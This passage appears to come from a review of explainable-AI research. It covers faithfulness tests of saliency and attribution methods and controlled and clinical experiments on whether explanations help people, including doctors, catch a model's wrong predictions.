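*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the scrambling test with 565 images and three networks. It compares the ranking of pixels before and after scrambling, where a correlation of 0 means no relation. On one network, the correlation was −0.01 for Grad-CAM, 0.01 for plain gradients, 0.21 for integrated gradients, 0.26 for LIME and 0.08 for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. However, the shapes in the LIME and KernelSHAP maps stayed very similar, with a correlation of about 0.87. Both methods colour whole patches taken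 from the image, so a user sees familiar outlines whether or not the network has learned anything. Maps from a SHAP variant built for neural networks also change after scrambling, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls checks like this one necessary but not sufficient. Even a program that used the network's weights only to generate random noise would pass this test, since new weights would give new noise.

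### Removing the marked pixels

A deletion test removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and tracks the predicted probability. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Researchers compare both results with those from a random order.

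*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM clearly outperformed random pixel order on 200 images. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, and its insertion area was 0.888, compared with 0.605. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, two versions of Grad-CAM had insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, but random order reached 0.902. The network seems to use evidence from the whole leaf, so it can classify the image from almost any selection of pixels and the map adds little.

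The result also depends on how researchers remove the pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. When they replaced parts of the scan with black, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for random order. When they made the network skip those parts instead, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. The likely reason is that a scan with black squares is unlike anything in the training data (covariate shift), so the network loses confidence whichever squares are black.

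Most of the methods that make a map for a specific class marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion areas, averaged over the three classes, ranged from 0.336 to more than 0.41. A doctor who judged the methods by whether they marked the lesion could have missed this difference.

Selvaraju and colleagues had run a similar test in 2016. They covered parts of 2,510 images, measured how the score changed, and correlated the changes with each method's heatmaps. The correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, and 0.168 for Guided Backprop. These correlations are low, and Guided Grad-CAM, which had the highest, failed the scrambling test two years later, so one good result is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

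### Rebuilding the predictions

Selbæk and Hammer's method of rebuilding a model's predictions from one curve per feature, described earlier, also tests explanations. They use *R*² to measure how closely the rebuilt predictions match the model's own on new cases, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always giving the model's average prediction.

On 13 public datasets, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, scored 0.70. Shuffling the values within each curve lowered every method's score below zero, so the score depends on what the explanation contains. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its score to 0.76, because LIME had mostly found the right patterns but made the effects too small.

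SHAP's lead seems to come from features that depend on one another, as they do in most real data. On artificial data with independent features, partial dependence plots did very slightly better.

The test scores curves averaged over many cases, which limits its use for decisions about individuals. A loan officer, for example, sees the SHAP values for one applicant, and these may still be wrong even though they add up to the prediction.

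They also tested six quality measures by damaging explanations on purpose and checking how often each measure ranked the intact version above the damaged one. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions with what happens when features are replaced by their averages, was right 98% of the time, and their own score was right 97% of the time. A measure called infidelity rated the intact explanation better than a shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features were right about a third of the time overall, so a developer who chose explanations by them would tend to choose the damaged ones.

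This table summarises the results. A dash means that none of these studies reports a result:

| Method | Scrambled weights | Removing or restoring pixels | Rebuilding predictions (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Passes, sometimes barely | – |
| Guided Backprop | Fails in 2018, passes a revised test in 2021 | Weak in 2016 | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fails | Best in 2016 | – |
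| Integrated gradients | Mixed, since outlines remain | – | – |
| LIME | Mixed, since outlines remain | – | 0.54 |
| SHAP | Mixed for KernelSHAP | – | 0.80 |

These tests need a score for each part of the input, so they don't apply directly to counterfactual images. Running the classifier on the edited image shows whether the label changes, but if the edit changed several things at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

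### Faithful or readable

A faithful visual explanation can still be unhelpful to its user. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a completely faithful explanation would be the full description of the network, which nobody could read. Selbæk and Hammer admit that a method could score well on their test but be useless in practice because it spreads its information across forty features.

Making a display easier to read can also make it less faithful. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replace heatmaps with simple line drawings meant to be easier to understand. Their program uses a separate model to measure how closely the drawing matches both the photograph and the classifier's predicted label, and adjusts the lines to improve the match. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the original classifier's computation. If the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma,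 the program would adjust the drawing to look more like a melanoma.

When people in an experiment miss a classifier's mistake, the visual explanation may have misrepresented the classifier, or it may have been accurate but too hard to read. Researchers can tell which only if they have tested the explanation against the classifier as well as on people.

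## Do explanations help people catch errors in controlled experiments?

To test an explanation, researchers usually give all participants the same predictions but show the explanation to only some of them. The participants are mostly lay people. Of the 22 such studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used lay users or online workers.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

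Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy mixes the two together. In this invented example, a radiologist reads 100 X-rays with a model that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20:

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct prediction | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Follows a wrong prediction | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
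| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

With explanations, the radiologist's accuracy rises by two points, but she misses 12 of the model's errors instead of 8. Her accuracy rises only because she has become more willing to agree with the model, which is usually right. Suppose the four extra errors are missed pneumonias and the six she now avoids were false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm is then much worse off.

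For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *r*,

where *q* is the share of predictions that are correct, *a* is the share of correct predictions that the person follows, and *r* is the share of wrong ones that she overrides. If the model were right only half the time, the same radiologist would score 70% without explanations and 64% with them. Whether explanations appear to help therefore depends on *q*, which experimenters often choose themselves. With a very accurate model, overall accuracy reveals almost nothing about error-catching. At *q* = 0.98, overriding 40% of the errors instead of 60% lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

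Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a pattern much like the one in the invented example. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants saw labels from the language model GPT-4, 80% of which were correct. When GPT-4 also gave written reasons, participants followed 77% of its wrong labels, up from 71% with the labels alone, and about 86% of its correct ones, up from 83%. Accuracy rose from 72% to 74%, which was not significant, and each judgement took about five seconds longer.

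Not all of that 71% is the model's doing. When participants saw no labels, they still gave GPT-4's wrong answer 53% of the time, because cases that mislead GPT-4 tend to mislead people too. To separate influence from coincidence, many researchers ask for an answer before showing the prediction and then allow a change. They can then calculate two shares:

- relative AI reliance: when the person is wrong at first and the model is right, how often she switches to the right answer;
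- relative self-reliance: when the person is right at first and the model is wrong, how often she keeps her answer.

Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used a procedure like this, with two or more steps. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat a prediction differently from people who see it immediately, as most users of a real system would. Asking people how much they trust the model is no substitute for this procedure, since they can trust a model highly just because it agrees with them.

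### Finding a planted mistake

The best-known success for explanations is a 2016 experiment with LIME, a method that greys out patches of an image to see which ones matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. The photographs were chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, and the classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow.

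The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

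That is a big change for such a small experiment. But the experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have found the mistake just by looking at the pictures a second time. The mistake was also very easy to find, because a single visible cue always appeared in the background.

A second experiment used the text classifier that relied on words like "Posting" to recognise posts about atheism. Online workers compared its explanations with those of a classifier trained on cleaner data. The first classifier had the better test score, 94.0% against 88.6%, but on religious websites it was right only 57.3% of the time, against 69.0% for the second. With the best version of LIME, about nine in ten workers picked the classifier trained on cleaner data. Other workers improved the first classifier by marking words for removal, and each round took under four minutes. This is good evidence that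 explanations can reveal mistakes that don't show up in test scores. However, the workers knew they had to choose between two classifiers, whereas hospital staff with only one wouldn't know whether it had a flaw.

Adebayo and colleagues later tested that harder situation. In a 2020 experiment, they asked people to judge image classifiers, some deliberately defective. The participants mostly failed to identify the defective ones from heatmaps and relied on the predictions instead. In 2022, the team planted misleading cues in training images and tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, assuming that the user did not know which cue to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the cue was a background blur, which has no particular location. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on a cue when it did not, so a developer could waste time fixing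 a nonexistent problem.

### A readable model with an obvious flaw

Rudin wants people to read the model itself instead of an explanation of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether this helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other half saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for all but one, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

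The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom saw no model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so by one common definition it was the most interpretable. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. They should have followed it more closely, because on ordinary apartments the model's estimates were better than theirs.

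The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at $700,000 more than an apartment of the same size with one bathroom, which makes little sense for a one-bedroom home. People who had a model overestimated the price compared with people who had none. Those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than those who couldn't, even though the screen showed the weight that caused the mistake.

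A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before seeing the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it.

A fourth experiment with 800 people tested this. Some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model's mistake less than people who didn't. With the message, people corrected it more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

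This counts against one of Rudin's better arguments, that a judge needs to know a score's weights to adjust it for a fact it leaves out. Participants could see the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model left out, and those who also knew the model's weights adjusted less. Judges might do better than online workers who had practised on ten apartments, and a rule list might be easier to use than a linear formula. But readable weights alone don't seem to be enough. Showing too many may even do harm, since participants' estimates in the first two experiments were least accurate when they saw the eight-feature model's weights.

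The experiments do not weaken the case for inspecting a model before use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the model and noticed how much each bathroom raised the predicted price. They point out that finding such an input would have been harder with an opaque model. Searching for inputs that a model gets wrong is a different task from pricing one apartment after another. A bank can reasonably expect an interpretable model to help its analysts find mistakes in advance, but it has much less reason to expect loan officers to find the remaining ones during a working day.

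### Heatmaps and prototypes

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people distrust a prediction when its heatmap marks the wrong place. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some participants also saw a neural network's prediction, with or without one of three heatmaps. The real heatmap came from the network and mostly marked the eyes and the lines of the face. The second came from a different network that had learned to use the brightness of the background. The third was random and marked areas away from the face.

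| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the other network's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |

The network's predictions helped people, but none of the heatmaps significantly changed people's errors or how closely they followed the network. This was true even for photographs where the network did badly. People rated the real heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 for being easy to understand and seeming reasonable, and the random ones 4.7.

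The experiment could reliably detect only differences of a year or more, so the heatmaps may have had smaller effects. It was also sensible to follow the network despite a random heatmap, because the predictions were fairly good and the heatmap had nothing to do with the network, though the participants did not know this. One person who saw random heatmaps thought the network had done a poor job of recognising faces, but more or less followed it because the ages sounded mostly correct. A hospital that relies on heatmaps to make radiologists suspicious assumes they will react differently.

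In *HIVE*, a study of nearly 1,000 people, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones. They studied Grad-CAM heatmaps, BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and two networks that use prototypes. One of the prototype networks was the network that recognises birds by comparing parts of pictures, and the other arranges its comparisons in a decision tree.

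In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore provided some information, but not enough to rely on.

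The researchers hid the category names and used many pictures of birds, so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of what they already knew. A radiologist would bring her own knowledge, and might do better. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the test was unfair to prototype networks, because it hid their similarity scores and did not follow how they classify an image. But the decision tree has 511 branching points, and people in trial runs found the explanations overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked about only the last two steps in the final version. Showing participants a faithful explanation they couldn't take in would not have been a fairer test of whether it helps them.

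Participants' judgements of which image regions looked alike also differed from the networks' matches. This supports the worry that a person who sees two similar patches side by side may be wrong about why the network matched them.

People still wanted the explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. In a cancer clinic, that would be a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that let people identify the right prediction no more than half the time.

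### Reasons in words

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal, Weld and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Written reasons did not prevent this, though they seem more promising than heatmaps because people can argue with them. The researchers tested explanations on product reviews and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They used models about as accurate as the participants, since a person and a model can help each other most when neither is clearly better. People working with a model did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain.

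Language models can now write fluent reasons for any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the prediction of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

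None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw predictions alone. There was weaker evidence that mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect, and extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some readers off. When the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so this finding is less certain than the main result, but it would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not improve people's accuracy.

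Readers had little way of checking these explanations, because an explanation based on study time and parents' education can sound equally plausible for a student who passes and one who fails.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students in which the effect of explanations varied with the task. The first two used visual puzzles that asked students to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw a prediction, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

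The second experiment had 100 students, with 20 in each group, and the third gave LSAT questions to 80 more. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right about six out of ten. They counted an error as corrected only if the student rejected the model's wrong answer and also found the right one:

| Task and form of help | Followed correct predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
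|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language model's reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: experts' reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, none of the differences between forms of help were significant, though participants given written reasons were the worst at correcting errors. On the LSAT questions, students who read the language model's reasons did best on every measure, including following the model and correcting it, and were more accurate than the model itself.

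The result rests on few cases. Each student saw four wrong predictions, and one group corrected 38 out of 80 errors while the other corrected 22 out of 80. The paper also gives identical test statistics for corrected errors and overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence on errors is. The model as well as the material differed between the puzzles and the LSAT questions. Even the best group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

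### Highlighting doubtful claims

Most explanations give reasons to believe a prediction, but a display can instead point to the parts that someone ought to check. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people answers that a language model had written from documents about a fictional company. Many of the answers contained planted claims that the documents contradicted or did not support. Participants took a three-question quiz on each answer and could check the documents.

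| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written reasons | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped. Adding written reasons brought no measurable benefit, although participants tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. Participants opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers when they had the reasons, and about 12 times when they had only the two colours. The evidence for this drop is weak, but some participants said that the reasons saved them effort. If so, they were partly relying on the reasons instead of doing the check that the highlights were meant to prompt.

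The highlights came from a detector that classified about 97% of sentences correctly. To test the effect of a worse detector, the researchers flipped the labels for 10 of 20 further answers. Quiz accuracy was 90.0% on the other ten answers and 78.6% on those with flipped labels, about the same as it had been without highlights. Participants knew that the highlights could be wrong. However, they all did this part last, and the ten answers with flipped labels may have been harder, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

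### Why the results differ

Explanations help little on average. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. A larger 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that explanations made no significant difference to this. Raees and Papangelis also list feature-based and example-based explanations among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance.

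Raymond Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that explanations help people make better decisions only when they make the answer easier to verify. This fits most of the experiments. A student can compare each step of an argument about an LSAT question with the question's text, and an employee can compare a highlighted sentence with a company document. But knowing that a network looked at someone's eyes does not help anyone verify that the person is 43. A written account of a visual puzzle is in between, because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes before checking them.

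The apartment example shows that people may miss an error even when they are able to check for it. The screen showed one bedroom and three bathrooms from the start, but people often did not use this information until a message pointed it out.

The results also depend on whether the researchers knew about the error beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues planted a cue that LIME could display. If the wolves had differed from the huskies in the overall brightness of the photographs, LIME's patches would probably have revealed nothing, and the students might have trusted the classifier more after seeing them. An experiment with a planted, visible mistake therefore gives an upper estimate of how often explanations would reveal mistakes nobody has thought of.

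Finally, participants in the two LIME experiments were judging a classifier, while most participants in the other experiments were judging single cases. A wolf classifier's use of snow is hard to miss when the explanations mark snow in many pictures, but one such picture means little. Selvaraju and colleagues were also examining a whole classifier when they noticed that it used faces and hair to tell doctors from nurses. A loan officer who sees one explanation for one applicant can't notice such a pattern, and by the time she has seen enough applicants to do so, the bank has already acted on the earlier predictions.

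## Do explanations help doctors and other professionals catch errors?

Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a heatmap that marks a patient's bones should make doctors doubt a prediction of pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether it does in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The question also matters to regulators, since the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

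### Heatmaps outside the lungs

The participants reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, and about half of the participants also saw heatmaps with the predictions. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three.

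University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registry entry, lists three versions of the bias. In one, the model always gave a high chance of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. In another, it gave a high chance of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. In the third, it gave a high chance of COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses were normal.

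For the age bias, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Low bone density is a sign of old age, so the network's heatmaps marked bones outside the lungs, which was visible evidence of a problem.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Ordinary predictions | 75.9% |
| Ordinary predictions and heatmaps | 77.4% |
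| Biased predictions | 61.7% |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The best estimate is therefore that the heatmaps undid about a fifth of the harm, but the difference, which the researchers report as 2.3 points because of rounding, was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have undone almost two-thirds of the harm or added to it.

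Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what a heatmap is and what a particular one means. A doctor who sees colour over the collarbones may also assume the heatmap is imprecise and the model is fine. Better training might help. But the researchers chose a fault that a heatmap could show, and a model used in a hospital may have one that is harder to see.

### Following wrong advice

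The harm from the biased predictions is not surprising, because suggestions strongly affect even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. They also saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

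| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the gap between its columns also includes the help from correct suggestions. The error rate of 30% is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Still, a suggested category was enough to mislead the radiologists, even without an explanation to persuade them.

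In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Teaching doctors about AI doesn't fully protect them from wrong advice. In a further trial, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified advice. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

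A model can also mislead a radiologist by missing a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A heatmap is unlikely to help with this kind of error, because it draws attention to what the model detected and the cancer is somewhere else.

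### Fifty-one studies of medical images

In May 2026, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies used heatmaps or similar displays. The table counts only those that measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed | No effect | Harm |
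|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the studies that measured trust, 73% found that explanations increased it, but only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Both studies that found this benefit used special designs that made clinicians compare similar cases or weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis.

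The other four studies are less encouraging. In one, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Coloured maps made no difference to 16 orthopaedists. Six clinicians who saw prototypes and scores for medical concepts became more confident in the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

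Explanations easily raise clinicians' trust in a system. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a typical example, ten nuclear medicine radiologists became more willing to adopt a simulated system for staging lung cancer when it included explanations. They also thought the explanations would help them confirm or challenge the system's recommendations. But in one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood a model's explanations.

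Many of the 23 studies that found better diagnostic decisions compared clinicians who had a model and its explanation with clinicians who had neither, so the prediction alone may have produced the improvement. A study can also look favourable because it never tests bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy but included only cases where the advice was correct, so explanations that made people accept all advice would have done well too.

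Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, which adds up to 52, one more than the number of studies they reviewed. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and the median study had ten. Even some of the eight low-risk studies provide little evidence about doctors. The largest had 118 participants, who were not medical experts.

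The table is therefore a rough guide. The 51 studies also do not include the Michigan experiment, which had 457 participants, more than half as many as the 861 in the 51 studies combined.

### Neurosurgeons, radiologists and an emergency department

One of the eight highly rated studies separates the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing the model's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap, about seven more correct answers in 875 readings, was not statistically significant.

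Nearly all the neurosurgeons' improvement came before they saw a heatmap, although Ud Din and colleagues count this as a study in which explanations improved decisions. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made because of the explanations, 31% were wrong. They ended up about as accurate as the model, which was right 88.0% of the time. A hospital that wanted its doctors to catch the model's mistakes would hope that doctors and model together did clearly better than either alone.

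Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, studied wrong suggestions more directly. They collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists, some of whom saw heatmaps, either alone or with numerical information about the suspicious area. Neither kind of explanation reduced overreliance. Encouraging the radiologists beforehand to think well or badly of AI also made little difference.

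The researchers had made these explanations by hand, which is why Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their 51. This could have affected the result in either direction. A handmade explanation for a wrong suggestion may be more convincing than a real heatmap, which sometimes marks an absurd place. But the Michigan heatmaps did mark absurd places, and they did not clearly help. One possible reason comes from an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

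Laboratory experiments leave out much of a doctor's working day. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians a model's readings of chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, as they treated patients. The model was accurate, but according to Ud Din and colleagues the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the display neither caused nor prevented errors. The physicians may already have had better information, such as the patient's history and test results, or been too busy to look at the display.

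In a later, more successful deployment, a system that explained its readings of neck-artery scans in real time significantly improved diagnosis at three centres. However, Ud Din and colleagues do not separate the effect of the system's explanations from that of its predictions.

### Right and wrong predictions counted separately

Only a few studies report professionals' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of children's faces. The researchers chose 18 photographs so that the model got two-thirds of them right. Each geneticist gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again. Thirteen also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and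 mouth had influenced the prediction.

Correct predictions raised the geneticists' accuracy by 19 percentage points without explanations and by 15 with them. Wrong predictions lowered it by 21 points without explanations and by 20.5 with them, so the explanations did almost nothing to stop the geneticists from giving up correct answers.

The explanations may have raised some doubts, though. When the model was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale among geneticists who saw explanations, and by 0.06 among the others. In a clinic, a doubtful geneticist could order a genetic test before telling the family anything. The experiment didn't offer that option, so it could have missed a real benefit. But the difference between the groups is small, and the researchers did not report a significance test for it.

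The counts in the 2026 review need to be read with some care. Ud Din and colleagues list this study as finding favourable views of heatmaps, but Sümer and colleagues report that its participants approached the explanations with scepticism.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) also separated right predictions from wrong ones. Their network had done well on test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. In the study, 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant saw the network's heatmap first and then its answer.

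This feedback improved students' accuracy when the model was right, but not when it was wrong or when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Trust in the model fell during the study, so the students seem to have noticed that it was unreliable without getting better at telling which of its answers to reject.

### Sonographers and dermatologists

Two studies from 2025 found more mixed results. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The participants assessed 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. Each explanation showed the prototypes that the model had matched to the image.

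Clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without the model's estimates, 15.7 with them and 14.3 with explanations as well. The last improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. After seeing them, one clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%.

To measure how far people moved towards the model, the researchers used the weight of advice:

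weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

If a clinician first guesses 200 days, the model estimates 220 and the clinician settles on 213, the weight on the model's estimate is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 with the model's estimates alone. It was 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant.

The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. Reliance counted as appropriate when a clinician went with the better estimate, whether the model's or their own. This happened for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, clinicians ignored a better model estimate about twice as often as they relied on a worse one.

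So overreliance was not the main problem here, perhaps because the model was much better than the clinicians at an unfamiliar task. Sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than guess its age by eye. A display that made them more suspicious of the model would probably have increased their errors.

The clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not use these traits to choose which staff should see explanations, though it might find out by testing each person on old cases.

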